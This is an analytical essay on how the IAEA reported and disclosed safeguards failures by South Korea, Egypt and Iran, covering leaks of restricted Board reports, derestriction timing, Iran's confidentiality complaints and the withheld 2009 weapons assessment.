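The evidence on plutonium was older. In November 1997 the Agency found two suspicious particles in samples from a hot cell in Seoul, but treated the result cautiously because the technique was new. When the Agency raised the matter in 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge separating any plutonium. South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004, more than six years after the Agency found the particles, and after further samples had confirmed the first result.

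South Korea had also given the Agency false accounts. It listed the fuel as still in the reactor on 31 May 1982, although its scientists had already dissolved it, and in 1983 it wrote off the same fuel as unirradiated. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Seoul's Nuclear Sins in Past*, a diplomatic source in Vienna doubted this and pointed to the 14 government scientists involved in the laser work, the expensive equipment and the earlier efforts to deceive the Agency.

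### South Korea's report becomes public

The IAEA publicly announced the laser experiments around the start of September 2004, while its first inspectors were still in South Korea and before the Board had a written report. On 13 September, in remarks published as *A matter of serious concern*, ElBaradei (2004) told the Board that South Korea had also failed to report uranium conversion and plutonium separation.

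The written report, marked "For official use only", followed on 11 November, five days after the third inspection visit ended. The Board discussed it on 26 November and derestricted it the same day, so anyone could read about the quantities, the refused visits and the false accounts. The report mentions foreign help for the laser programme but does not identify the suppliers.

Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), a polemical press analysis, claims that South Korean officials pressed ElBaradei to leave the enrichment out of his report. This is thin evidence, and any such pressure failed, since his report describes the enrichment at length.

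The IAEA (2004) also published the conclusion of the Board's chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada. The Board shared ElBaradei's "serious concern", but noted that the quantities were not significant and welcomed South Korea's cooperation. It did not adopt a resolution, find South Korea in non-compliance or report the case to the UN Security Council.

Coverage of South Korea in the annual texts then shrank. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay 2015) traces this using IAEA documents and interviews with current and former officials. The implementation report for 2004 had a separate section on South Korea that repeated much of the special report. The front page of the public Statement referred to it only as one of three unnamed states that had failed to report past activities "of varying significance". For 2005 and 2006 South Korea was listed among states whose evaluation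 was continuing, and for 2007 it received the broader conclusion. The Secretariat explained how it had reached that conclusion in an appendix to the restricted report, so the public, which could read the evidence against South Korea in detail, had to take its clearance largely on trust.

### Egypt's failures and the leak of February 2005

In Egypt's case, Secretariat staff noticed scientific publications describing materials and experiments that Egypt had not declared. The head of the safeguards department, Pierre Goldschmidt, raised the matter with Egypt's atomic energy authority in September 2004. Inspectors visited the research centre at Inshas, near Cairo, in October and carried out further inspections in early 2005.

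ElBaradei's special report, GOV/2005/9, is dated 14 February 2005. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, written after he had left the Agency, sets out its main findings. Egypt had not declared:

- 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal and 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds;
- fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent, some of which scientists had used in dissolution experiments;
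- the irradiation of uranium and thorium samples between 1990 and 2003, and their dissolution in three undeclared laboratories;
- design information for a pilot plant and a plant producing radioisotopes.

Egypt published its own account first. It issued a press statement on 25 January 2005, and at its request the IAEA circulated the text on 8 February in a document for general distribution, *Communication dated 1 February 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005). Egypt's account was therefore available from the IAEA six days before the Board received the Secretariat's.

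The news agency AFP quoted from the special report on 14 February, the date of the report itself and two weeks before the Board's meeting opened on 28 February. AFP's story, which appeared in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, included the report's main judgement, that Egypt's "repeated failures" were "a matter of concern". It also described the 67 kilograms of uranium, the irradiation experiments, the missing design information, and traces of plutonium in hot cells that Egypt attributed to contamination. It included Egypt's explanation that it had been unclear about its obligations for small quantities used in research. The story wrongly described the uranium compound, uranium tetrafluoride, as a gas. The compound is a solid that needs further conversion before enrichment.

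AFP also quoted a senior diplomat close to the IAEA, who called the incidents minor, said some went back 40 years, and thought them not comparable even to South Korea's. The story does not mention the enriched fuel rods, or that the irradiation had continued until 2003. It is unclear whether the diplomat also supplied the report. Newspaper readers learned of several findings two weeks before the Board met, but the diplomat's assessment emphasized the oldest and least troubling ones.

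The Board again responded with a summary by its chair instead of a resolution. It did not request the release of the Egyptian report, so the text became public by another route. In 2009 Goldschmidt cited the South Korean report from the IAEA's website and the Egyptian one from a copy posted by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

| Stage | Public information on South Korea | Public information on Egypt |
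|---|---|---|
| Before the special report | IAEA announcement; ElBaradei's remarks | Egypt's own press statement |
| Special report | Full text after 15 days | Press quotations the same day, later an unofficial copy |
| Annual texts for 2004 | An unnamed reference on the Statement's front page | A short passage in the IAEA's annual report |
| Annual texts for 2005–2007 | Evaluation continuing, then the broader conclusion | Nothing on the investigation |
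| Statement for 2008 | Case already settled | Issues from 2005 "no longer outstanding" |

The short passage on Egypt is in the IAEA's *Annual Report 2004* (2005), a public account of all the Agency's work. According to the passage as Goldschmidt quotes it, the Agency had found documents suggesting unreported material and was still checking Egypt's declarations. Egypt's case then disappeared from the restricted reports as well; Findlay found no mention of it in the implementation reports for 2005 to 2007.

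### What the implementation report for 2008 disclosed

Goldschmidt argued in February 2009 that the silence gave "the false impression that this issue had been resolved". The special report had described verification of Egypt's declarations as continuing, but almost four years later the Board had received no update. He thought the Board should have asked for one long before.

In spring 2009 someone leaked the implementation report for 2008, which contained a page on Egypt. Goldschmidt (2009), in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt*, examined it line by line just before the Board's June meeting. Between 2004 and 2006, Egypt had handed over nuclear material that it had failed to report. After October 2006 its atomic energy authority searched the whole country and found more, including depleted uranium. Environmental samples taken at Inshas in 2007 and 2008 contained particles of highly enriched uranium.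 The IAEA had not identified their source, although Egypt thought contaminated transport containers might have brought them in.

The same page disclosed that in 2004 the authority had told the IAEA it lacked the power to control all nuclear material in Egypt. ElBaradei had left this out of the special report a few months later, although it directly affected whether Egypt's declarations could be complete.

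The Secretariat declared the issues from 2005 "no longer outstanding" without explaining how Egypt had resolved them. It also gave Egypt the standard conclusion that declared material remained in peaceful activities. Goldschmidt calls this correct but misleading, because the problem in Egypt was undeclared material. Even governments that received every restricted report had to wait to learn about the additional material and the particles. Goldschmidt thinks the Secretariat should have reported the material by May 2007 and the particles by May 2008. Releasing the implementation reports for those years would not have informed the public of these findings, because the reports did not include them.

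Goldschmidt did not accuse Egypt of running a weapons programme, and he saw no grounds for concluding that it had deliberately evaded safeguards or had a policy of concealment. He had led the department that investigated Egypt, so he was not a detached critic. Heinonen told Findlay that Goldschmidt had wanted at the time to accuse Egypt officially of non-compliance.

### The dispute over non-compliance

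Goldschmidt maintains that both countries were in non-compliance, regardless of the words ElBaradei used. In his February 2004 report on Libya, ElBaradei had used the word "breach", and the Board still found Libya in non-compliance. It then reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and Libya was not penalized. Goldschmidt wanted the Board to treat South Korea and Egypt the same way, retrospectively. He also proposed that the Board treat every future special report as a report of non-compliance unless the text stated otherwise.

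The Board's defenders pointed first to the small scale of South Korea's experiments. Australia told the Board in November 2004 that they were small, brief and discontinued, and that not every safeguards breach amounts to non-compliance. Goldschmidt answers that the Board did not consider Iran's centrifuge tests trivial, though they used only 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. This is a good argument against judging by quantity alone, but a weaker one for treating the countries alike, since Goldschmidt himself found no sign of military involvement in South Korea or Egypt.

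Both governments also cooperated once the investigations were under way. ElBaradei blamed Egypt's failures on poor oversight and neglect, and was told that the Egyptians had tried to delay the first inspection because they were embarrassed by the state of the site. South Korea deserves less credit for cooperating, because it had earlier refused two visits and failed to acknowledge the plutonium work.

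The legal reply is that the Board has discretion. Under the Statute it "shall" report non-compliance, but under safeguards agreements it only "may", and in November 2003 the IAEA's lawyers concluded that the decision lay with the Board. Findlay adds in a footnote that the Secretariat did not share this conclusion with the Board. Carlson has suggested that "shall" applies to unambiguous cases, while "may" also covers inconclusive ones. South Korea and Egypt are hard to classify on this reading, because both had admitted their failures but nobody had detected a diversion.

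Politics also affected how the Board treated South Korea, which lobbied in Washington against being grouped with North Korea and Iran and was taking part in the talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. Goldschmidt thinks the Board then probably treated its leniency towards South Korea as a precedent for Egypt.

### Whether the choice of report followed a rule

Findlay compared the terms that Directors General used in eight cases with what the Board did next.

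| State | Director General's term | Board's response | Reported to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Non-compliance | Resolution | Council already involved |
| Romania | Non-compliance (orally) | Chair's statement | Yes, for information |
| North Korea | Non-compliance | Resolution | Yes |
| Iran | Breach | Resolution | Yes |
| Libya | Breach | Resolution | Yes, for information |
| South Korea | Failures to report; serious concern | Chair's statement | No |
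| Egypt | Repeated failures; matter of concern | Chair's statement | No |
| Syria | None | Resolution | Yes |

The milder wording for South Korea and Egypt coincided with a milder response, but the Board found Syria in non-compliance even though the Director General had not used that term. The table also leaves out every case that never reached the Board separately. Inspectors and the Director General filter out what they consider minor, despite the reporting duty in the Statute, and no current or former official could confirm to Findlay that the Secretariat has written guidelines for this filtering.

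In 2013 Uzbekistan failed to declare small amounts of nuclear material and some small-scale activities. From the published description, this resembles what Egypt had done, but the Secretariat gave it only a brief passage in the implementation report and the public Statement. Goldschmidt defends the special report on Egypt on the grounds that Egypt's failures were numerous and went on for a long time, although few of them would have justified a special report on their own. That distinction is reasonable, but nobody had written it down as a test.

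Peter Jenkins, a former British governor on the Board, identified features common to the cases that the Board did report for non-compliance, including concealment, deliberate failure to declare material, and grounds to suspect an intention to develop the capacity for nuclear weapons. His list describes the Board's past decisions fairly well, but it is less useful to the Secretariat, which has to choose which document will carry its findings before it knows a state's intentions.

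Findlay recommends that the IAEA publish the implementation report with more detail on individual states, and that the Board report all non-compliance to the Security Council, at least for information. He prefers this to a strict rule because he expects that governments would contest every term in the rule, and he values the room for diplomacy. Goldschmidt has some evidence that naming states works even in a restricted document. The implementation report for 2000 named five states that had not agreed to provide early design information on new plants, and a year later all but Iran had agreed.

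Goldschmidt also anticipated the objection that, if every special report implied non-compliance, as he proposed, the Secretariat might put serious breaches in the annual report instead, with less detail. In February 2009 he judged this very unlikely, because the Secretariat could not risk covering up something that later proved to be a sign of a hidden programme. His article that June is evidence against that judgment, since it describes the Secretariat putting new findings about Egypt in the annual report, late and without much explanation.

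The Agency can also use a special report as a threat. After an IAEA official mentioned the enriched uranium particles in a conference speech, Egypt's ambassador wrote a letter accusing the Agency of disclosing classified information. ElBaradei told him to withdraw the letter, or the Board would receive a detailed account of the incompetence the Agency had encountered in Egypt. A conciliatory letter arrived within days. Findlay counts this as a success for ElBaradei. It settled the quarrel, but the Board never received the detailed account.

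## The quarterly Iran reports: how they reach the press and when they are released

South Korea and Egypt were each the subject of one special report, but the Director General has written a new report on Iran for nearly every regular Board meeting since 2003. The IAEA calls these its quarterly reports. They carry the same restrictions as other Board papers, but news agencies often quote them on the day the Secretariat sends them out, and the Board has released several within three weeks.

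### From GovAtom to the IAEA's website

The Secretariat posts each report on GovAtom, its website for member states, shortly before the Board meets. Six reports from 2004, 2005 and 2015 came out between 6 and 17 days before the meeting. Staff also give member states informal technical briefings, so diplomats may learn more than the report contains. In its 2021 letter, which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/954, Iran complained that these briefings contained "very detailed but unnecessary information".

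Reporters usually see the reports within a day of their circulation. The Associated Press (2026) saw the report of 27 February 2026 on the day the Secretariat circulated it. Reuters saw the report of 13 November 2026 equally fast, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), a story from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. Both stories quote whole sentences, so the reporters had the full text or long extracts.

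Diplomats then help reporters interpret the report. In the November story, an unnamed "senior diplomat" said that nobody knew the location or status of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. The Secretariat had written almost the same thing in the report, so readers could not tell whether the diplomat had separate knowledge or was repeating the text. Such comments can also mislead, as when a diplomat in 2005 played down Egypt's failures by pointing to the oldest ones.

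Sometimes the whole document appears online before the Board has discussed it. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, posted the IAEA's June 2004 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), before the Board met on 14 June. The Indian journalist Siddharth Varadarajan (2005) posted the full text of a later report on his blog, under the title *IAEA Director-General's Confidential Report on Iran, November 18, 2005*, three days before the Board met and with the restricted marking still on it.

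By the time a Board meeting opens, the Director General can assume that journalists know what is in his report. At a press conference on 6 March 2006, ElBaradei introduced the subject of Iran with the words "As many of you have reported on my report" (*Press Conference with Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, 2006). He then summarised his findings, although he did not expect the Board to discuss them until the next day at the earliest.

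The Board can release the report during its meeting, but this does not happen automatically. An IAEA official told McIntosh and Burr that the Board had derestricted the report of February 2015 "at the request of a Member State". The IAEA then stamps the date on the first page and can put the document on its public website. According to its stamp, the Board derestricted the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025, GOV/2025/10) at its meeting on 5 March 2025.

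Since 2006 the IAEA has also sent the reports to the UN Security Council, so a second organisation with its own rules on publication receives the same text. Annan (2006), then UN Secretary-General, forwarded a letter in which ElBaradei said that the Board had asked him to send the Council all IAEA reports and resolutions on safeguards in Iran. By September 2010 the Director General was addressing his report to the Board and "in parallel, to the Security Council" (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council*, 2010).

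### How long the restriction lasts

The earliest report in the table below is GOV/2004/60, of 1 September 2004. RFE/RL (2004), an American-funded broadcaster, described it the same day from agency reports. The Acronym Institute called it "widely leaked" in a note beside ElBaradei's *Introductory Remarks by IAEA Director General Dr. Mohamed ElBaradei* (2004). The IAEA (2004) derestricted it on 18 September, according to the stamp on the report. The IAEA's report of 15 November 2004, which has the same title as the June one, also reached the press before it was derestricted. News agencies said on 15 November that they had copies, according to RFE/RL's *IAEA Report Leaves Doubts Over Iran's Nuclear Intentions* (2004).

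The earliest public account found of the 2 September 2005 report is Iran Watch's *Press Release Concerning IAEA Report on Iranian Nuclear Program* (2005), dated 5 September. Iran Watch is an American website that collects documents on Iran's weapons programmes.

| Date of issue | First public account found | Derestricted | Days to first account | Days to derestriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2004 | 1 September | 18 September | 0 | 17 |
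| 15 November 2004 | 15 November | 29 November | 0 | 14 |
| 2 September 2005 | 5 September | No date found | 3 or fewer | Unknown |
| 18 November 2005 | 21 November | No date found | 3 or fewer | Unknown |
| 19 February 2015 | Before release; no exact date found | 4 March | Fewer than 13 | 13 |
| 26 February 2025 | No date found | 5 March | Unknown | 7 |
| 27 February 2026 | 27 February | No date found | 0 | Unknown |
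| 13 November 2026 | 13 November | No date found | 0 | Unknown |

Four of the eight reports reached the press on the day of issue. The figures for the two 2005 reports are upper limits, since a news agency may have quoted either one sooner. The Board released the February 2015 report 13 days after issue, although McIntosh and Burr write that it leaked "weeks" before its release.

The four known waits for derestriction average just under 13 days. The Board released the South Korean report after 15 days, so Iran's treatment in 2004 was not unusual. Both periods are much shorter than the two to three years the Secretariat proposed in 1996 for ordinary Board papers.

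The release date seems to depend more on the Board's calendar than on the leak. In September and November 2004 the Board acted four or five days after its meeting opened, and in March 2015 it acted two days after. A report that the Secretariat finishes early therefore stays restricted for longer, regardless of what newspapers have printed.

A report may have been derestricted even if no date is listed. The marking on an unofficial copy may also be outdated, because it shows only the document's status when someone saved the copy.

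### What Iran complained about in 2005 and 2021

Iran has objected to leaks for almost as long as the reports have existed. On 2 March 2005 its delegate Cyrus Nasseri told the Board that secrecy "has not been kept" despite repeated requests, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Expresses Concern to IAEA on Revelations of Confidential Information* (2005). He said threats to attack the inspected sites made the leaks more serious.

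Iran put the complaint in writing that September, in a long document that the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/657, *Communication dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005). Iran wrote that the Director General's reports "have always been released to the western media" before the Board met. It said that information about military sites had also come out, along with a report on plutonium research that the Deputy Director General had not yet presented to the Board. According to Iran, ElBaradei had told his staff to respect confidentiality, but without tangible results.

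Iran linked the leaks to access by asking the Agency to bear its confidentiality problems in mind when requesting visits to military sites. Even a leak of harmless text can therefore hinder inspectors, because it gives the inspected state a reason to refuse them access. Inspectors cannot easily tell whether the state's concern is sincere or a pretext.

In 2005 Iran also thought the reports were too long. Each one repeated the history of its programme over 26 years, which in Iran's view made old, settled questions look new. Iran suggested short updates that referred to earlier reports, saying these were all "already available at the IAEA site". It objected to early leaks but treated later official publication as a convenience.

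Iran also discussed the latest report in public before ElBaradei presented it to the Board. It quoted several paragraphs in INFCIRC/657, which the IAEA gave general distribution on 15 September. ElBaradei presented the report four days later, in his *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* (2005). INFCIRC/657 also quotes what the British and Greek governors had said at a Board meeting in March 2003.

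The next major complaint followed another leak. In early December 2020 Reuters obtained a confidential IAEA report on Iran's plans to install more advanced uranium-enrichment centrifuges at its Natanz plant. Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, protested on Twitter, according to Press TV's *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info after report leaked* (2020). Two months later he sent the letter that became INFCIRC/954.

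He quoted the 2005 complaint in it with one word changed. In the 2021 version, the western media had always released the reports, whereas in the original someone had released them *to* the western media. The change may be a copying error, but it matters because the original complaint was about the person who supplied the document.

The letter contains four main objections:

- **Detail.** The IAEA publishes amounts of nuclear material to the gram, as well as information on how Iran builds and operates its plants. Iran considers this far more than the Board needs.
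- **GovAtom.** More than 1,000 people can read the reports there. Iran says that they include people who have left their country's mission but still have active accounts.
- **The Security Council.** Iran says that the Council makes reports public before the Board has decided to release them. It adds that it does not know how the Secretariat sends the reports to the Council.
- **Consent.** The Board derestricts reports without Iran's agreement.

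Iran gives no example of the Council releasing a report early, so its third objection is hard to check. Iran accepts that the 2015 nuclear deal required the Agency to update the Council, and objects only to how the Agency and the Council handle the reports.

Iran's thirteen proposals include a secure channel to the Council, a visit by an Iranian delegation to Vienna to see how the Agency protects information, and a confidentiality commission like the one at the international chemical weapons body. Iran also wants the reports to go only to the 35 members of the Board. That would reduce the number of readers, but the countries with the most advanced nuclear industries would nearly always keep their access because the Board reserves seats for them. If those governments are the main source of leaks, the reform would mostly exclude people who were not leaking.

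Iran's wish for less detail is also selective. In June 2024 its mission in Vienna published a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on two reports, and the state news agency, IRNA, printed the commentary in full as *Iran releases note on Grossi's reports to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024). The mission complained that the Secretariat had not faithfully reported Iran's acceptance of 14 new inspectors. It also disclosed the findings of several formal statements the Agency had sent Iran about its nuclear accounts, which are more closely guarded than the Board reports.

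The security argument deserves more weight, since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear plants in June 2025. But it applies to official releases as well as leaks. A description of a plant that helps an attacker will usually still help when the Board releases it a week or two later. A ban on early leaks would therefore do little for Iran's security unless the Agency also cut the detail or kept the reports restricted. This is probably why Iran moved from complaining about leaks to demanding a veto over publication.

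### Whether the Board needs Iran's consent

The wording of Article 5 gives Iran a strong case against the publication of figures on its nuclear material. The IAEA obtains its figures on Iran's uranium by implementing the safeguards agreement, so the ban on publication covers them, and the exception for the Board does not extend to the public. The Board is part of the Agency, so its decision to release a report cannot replace Iran's consent.

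Read strictly, the clause on publishing summaries is even narrower than Iran suggests, because it covers only nuclear material, and the reports also describe buildings, equipment, letters and meetings. Iran's consent would not make such a report a summary under the clause. A state can presumably waive a protection that exists for its own benefit, but the legal basis for publication would then be the waiver, not the clause.

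Iran's case is weaker for information the IAEA obtained under other arrangements. From January 2016 to February 2021, the Agency also monitored Iran's commitments under the 2015 deal. The passages Iran quotes from the deal require the Agency to take every precaution to protect secrets and to follow its own rules on protecting information. They do not give Iran a veto over publication, and neither do the parts Iran quotes from Article 15 of the additional protocol.

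Iran could claim a veto over declassification under the Agency's 1997 confidentiality papers, but the rule, as Iran describes it, concerns a request about "a particular document". Iran has instead asked the Agency to treat everything it gathers in the country as confidential. Such a general request probably does not allow Iran to veto the declassification of every report the Director General writes.

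Article 5 may not cover the Agency's own conclusions, which is a further difficulty for Iran. If it does not, editors would have to separate conclusions from data sentence by sentence. The Board does not do this when it releases the whole text.

The Board's past practice also weakens Iran's case, though not decisively. Governments often interpret a treaty in light of how its parties have applied it, and by 2021 the Board had been releasing reports on Iran for more than 16 years. Gharibabadi evidently saw this risk, because he wrote that the Agency's behaviour in including so much detail "should not and may not establish a practice". A state that keeps objecting to a practice can more credibly say it never accepted it, but in 2005 Iran was objecting to something else, and it relied on the published reports when they supported its argument.

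It is unclear whether the IAEA ever answered the consent argument in writing. The Secretariat circulated the letter for information, without comment. The Board seems not to have been persuaded, since in March 2025 it released a report that gave the weight of one batch of Iranian uranium as 302.7 kilograms and named the plant where inspectors had checked it. Iran could take the dispute to an arbitral tribunal under its safeguards agreement, but the letter's thirteen proposals do not include arbitration.

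Other governments have supported secrecy in general terms. Iran says the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, shared its concern about leaks in 2005. In September 2020 the IAEA's General Conference urged the Director General to exercise "the highest vigilance" in protecting safeguards information. In the passage that Iran quotes, member states asked for better procedures "within the Secretariat" but did not mention their own handling of the reports.

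### Leaks by governments and leaks by the Secretariat

The best clue to the source of a leak is who had the document at the time. When Reuters or the Associated Press quotes a report that is already on GovAtom, any of the site's more than 1,000 users could have supplied it. Most of them work for governments, so a government is the likelier source. In its letter, Iran similarly blames either the website or the member states that use it. But the Secretariat's staff also had the report, and timing alone doesn't rule them out.

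A leak before circulation narrows the likely sources more than a later leak does. If the Deputy Director General's statement on plutonium reached the press in June 2005 before he delivered it, the most likely sources were his own staff or a delegation that had received an advance copy. Iran's account does not show which delegations had one.

The source is harder to identify when the leak concerns laboratory results. In 2003 inspectors took samples at Natanz that contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran says the results were "immediately released to the media" and that diplomats in Vienna were already discussing them. By then either the Secretariat or one of several governments could have been the source.

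Iran has also accused former staff, whose duty of confidentiality continues after they leave. In its letter, Iran asks the Agency to investigate Olli Heinonen, the former head of safeguards, and to check whether former officials can still use GovAtom. But it does not identify any document or fact that Heinonen disclosed. The outcome of these complaints is not public.

The IAEA wrote in an older history of its safeguards that since 1970 "there has not been any substantiated case" of unauthorised disclosure of safeguards information, and that no government under safeguards had complained. People still quote the passage as evidence that an international inspectorate can keep secrets.

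The part about complaints was out of date by 2005 at the latest. The part about substantiated cases may still be literally true, but it is weaker than it sounds. It covers the Agency's own conduct, so a leak by a member government would not count against it. A case also counts as "substantiated" only if someone investigates and identifies the source. That rarely happens with an anonymous leak, and an organisation that never looked for leakers could make the same claim.

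Egypt complained about the IAEA official's conference speech but backed down under pressure from ElBaradei. An official count of substantiated cases would probably omit this one, although the source was known and the facts were never in doubt.

This record does not show that the Secretariat leaks often, because most of the leaked documents are ones it wrote for other governments to read. The known complaints rarely involve the information that most needs protection, such as centrifuge designs and raw inspection data. The record therefore supports a narrower claim than the IAEA's, which is that the Agency may be fairly good at protecting what stays inside the Secretariat but has little control over documents once it has distributed them.

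### Who gains from an early leak

The people who leak the reports remain anonymous, so readers have to infer their motives from who uses the leaks. The clearest example is from 1 September 2004, when John Bolton, then the senior American official for arms control, publicly singled out the new report's statement that Iran planned to convert 37 tons of uranium concentrate into uranium hexafluoride. He called it "further strong evidence of the compelling need" to take Iran to the Security Council. Uranium hexafluoride is only the feed for enrichment, and Iran would still have had to enrich it to make a weapon.

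Iran's foreign ministry used the same report on the same day to argue that Iran was cooperating. Both governments had a reason to speak early, because the Board would not meet for another twelve days and most readers did not have the report to check either government's claims.

Governments that want the Board to act gain the most from this interval, because a headline about undeclared uranium puts pressure on undecided members before they receive their instructions. Iran complained in 2005 that American allegations about its military sites increased on the eve of Board meetings. But governments that want the Board to hold back can also use leaks. The press release of 5 September 2005 stressed the "steady progress" the IAEA was making with Iran, two weeks before the Board took up the report.

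The Secretariat may also benefit from the leaks. Public attention makes it harder for governments to ignore the inspectors' difficulties, and a leak attracts that attention without the Director General having to ask the Board for permission. ElBaradei's remark to the press in 2006 suggests that he had accepted the leaks as routine, though that is not evidence that he encouraged them.

Iran has adapted by publishing its own replies. After the report of 6 September 2010, it sent the IAEA an explanatory note, which the Agency published on 15 September as *Communication dated 14 September 2010 received from the Permanent Mission* (2010). Between December 2021 and March 2024, Iran published at least six such circulars on the disputed sites. Some of the Director General's later reports cite them in footnotes, so readers can follow both sides of the argument. Publishing these replies has probably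 served Iran better than its demands for secrecy.

The inspected state is at a disadvantage when it has had no time to respond. In its June 2024 commentary, Iran complained that the Agency had included a letter of 22 May in the report only days after Iran received it, without waiting for an answer. The complaint has some merit, but the Secretariat has to report by a fixed date each quarter, and if it had to wait for answers, a state could keep any issue out of the report by replying slowly.

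### What outsiders can check

An early copy of a report lets readers check other people's descriptions of it. The press release of September 2005 said that Iran had resumed "plutonium conversion" under IAEA control. Iran had in fact resumed uranium conversion, a step towards reactor fuel or enrichment. Plutonium would have suggested a more direct route to a bomb. Anyone with the full text of the report could have corrected the error at once. Iran complained that month that non-specialists were even confusing plutonium with polonium, a different element.

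Outside analysts can also redo simple calculations. The Associated Press story of February 2026 gives Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent as 440.9 kilograms, and quotes the Director General, Rafael Grossi, as saying it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. At 60 per cent, the stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, which gives between ten and eleven. But the Agency said in the same story that it could no longer verify the size or location of the stock, so this estimate holds only if the last known figure is still correct.

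Because the reports come out regularly, analysts can compare them over time. GOV/2025/10 refers to earlier reports by number and paragraph, so readers can trace when the Agency raised a question, what Iran replied and whether the assessment changed. For most other countries, the public has only a yearly line in the Safeguards Statement.

But outsiders cannot check the measurements, and an early result may mislead them. Particles found at Natanz in 2003, for example, looked like evidence that Iran had made highly enriched uranium. Iran said the contamination had come from abroad on second-hand centrifuge parts. In September 2004 ElBaradei told the Board that this seemed plausible, and a year later the Agency reported that its analysis tended "on balance" to support Iran's explanation for most of the particles. Iran argued that the Board had passed several resolutions before the technical work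 was finished. The Agency also found that Iran had concealed nuclear work until October 2003. Still, an accurate leak of a preliminary result gave the public a false impression for about two years.

Leaked copies can show wording that the Agency changed before it posted the official version. Iran says that the Secretariat first described a discrepancy in Iran's uranium accounts as "resolved" in one report of 26 February 2024 but as "rectified" in another of the same date, then reissued the reports on 2 March without a formal correction. "Resolved" suggests that the matter is closed, but the Agency went on to question the records of the laboratory the uranium had come from. GOV/2025/10 confirms that the Agency kept "rectified". An official copy posted after the Board meeting would show only the final text, so an outsider would need a copy saved or leaked before 2 March to test Iran's account.

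## The withheld weapons assessment of 2009 and the published annex of 2011

The Iran reports that reach the press contain only what the Secretariat has decided to tell governments. The Secretariat leaves out intelligence that it has not checked or that the supplying government will not let it share, and assessments that its experts have drafted but the Director General has not adopted. In 2009 several governments accused ElBaradei of suppressing an assessment of Iran's alleged nuclear weapons work. Two years later his successor, Yukiya Amano, sent the Board much of the same case as an annex to a regular Iran report, and the Board released it.

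The 2009 draft drew heavily on the "alleged studies", more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, videos and engineering drawings that the Agency learned of in 2005. They concern a uranium compound nicknamed "green salt", tests of high explosives, and a redesign of the Shahab-3 missile's re-entry vehicle to hold a new payload. According to intelligence officials cited in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009), an Iranian recruited by German intelligence passed the files to his wife shortly before his arrest, and she took them to Turkey and gave them to American authorities. The officials assumed he was dead.

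Governments already knew about these records in 2009. Heinonen, then head of safeguards, had described some of them to member states in a closed briefing in February 2008, and ElBaradei's reports had covered them since. In the August 2009 report, the Secretariat said the information was detailed enough that it "needs to be addressed by Iran". The dispute was about what the Agency's own experts had concluded from it.

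### Accusations and leaks, August to October 2009

On 19 August, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that, according to Western diplomats and Israeli officials, the Agency was holding back a classified annex by its inspectors (Ravid, 2009, *UN Watchdog Hiding Evidence on Iran Nuclear Program*). Five days later, an unnamed Israeli official accused ElBaradei of "dereliction of duty", according to The Himalayan Times' *Israel slams UN atomic agency chief* (2009). Critics wanted him to attach the safeguards department's assessment to his next report, according to *ElBaradei Foes Leak Stories to Pressure His Hand on Iran* (2009), by the news agency IPS. DW reported that the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, also said that information was missing and that it was in unpublished annexes.

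French officials had evidently already heard at least some of this information. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said that a technical briefing had included the missing details, according to a news report that the blog Common Sense Wonder reposted as *Accusations fly at IAEA over Iran* (2009). France's complaint was therefore partly that the details were not in writing. A written assessment would carry the Secretariat's authority, give the Board something to act on and, judging by earlier Iran reports, reach the newspapers within days.

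ElBaradei called the allegations "politically motivated and totally baseless" in his *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*. He said he had brought the Board all the information the Agency had critically assessed. In the same week, he told a closed session that if the intelligence was genuine, there was "a high probability" that Iran had done weapons work, and added that he should underline "if" three times.

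On 17 September the Associated Press reported that it had seen the document. *Nuclear agency says Iran can make bomb* (Jahn, 2009) described two versions, one of 67 pages and a newer one of more than 80. In both, the experts wrote that Iran had "sufficient information to be able to design and produce a workable implosion nuclear device". They also thought the missile's new payload was "quite likely to be nuclear", although Iran could not yet fit a warhead with any confidence that it would work. According to the draft, Ali Khamenei, now Iran's supreme leader, had endorsed a nuclear weapons programme at a meeting in 1984, which Iran denied.

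The Agency replied that it had "no concrete proof" of a past or present weapons programme in Iran (IAEA's *Recent Media Report on Iran* (2009)). The Mail & Guardian noted that the Agency did not comment on whether the document was authentic. A senior international official, speaking anonymously, confirmed to Jahn that the excerpts were accurate but called some of the wording outdated. He said the document was an "internal and constantly changing" record that the Agency would share with the Board only after finishing its investigation. The Agency's reply did not contradict the draft's main claim, because a country can know enough to design a bomb without anyone having proof that it has a programme to build one.

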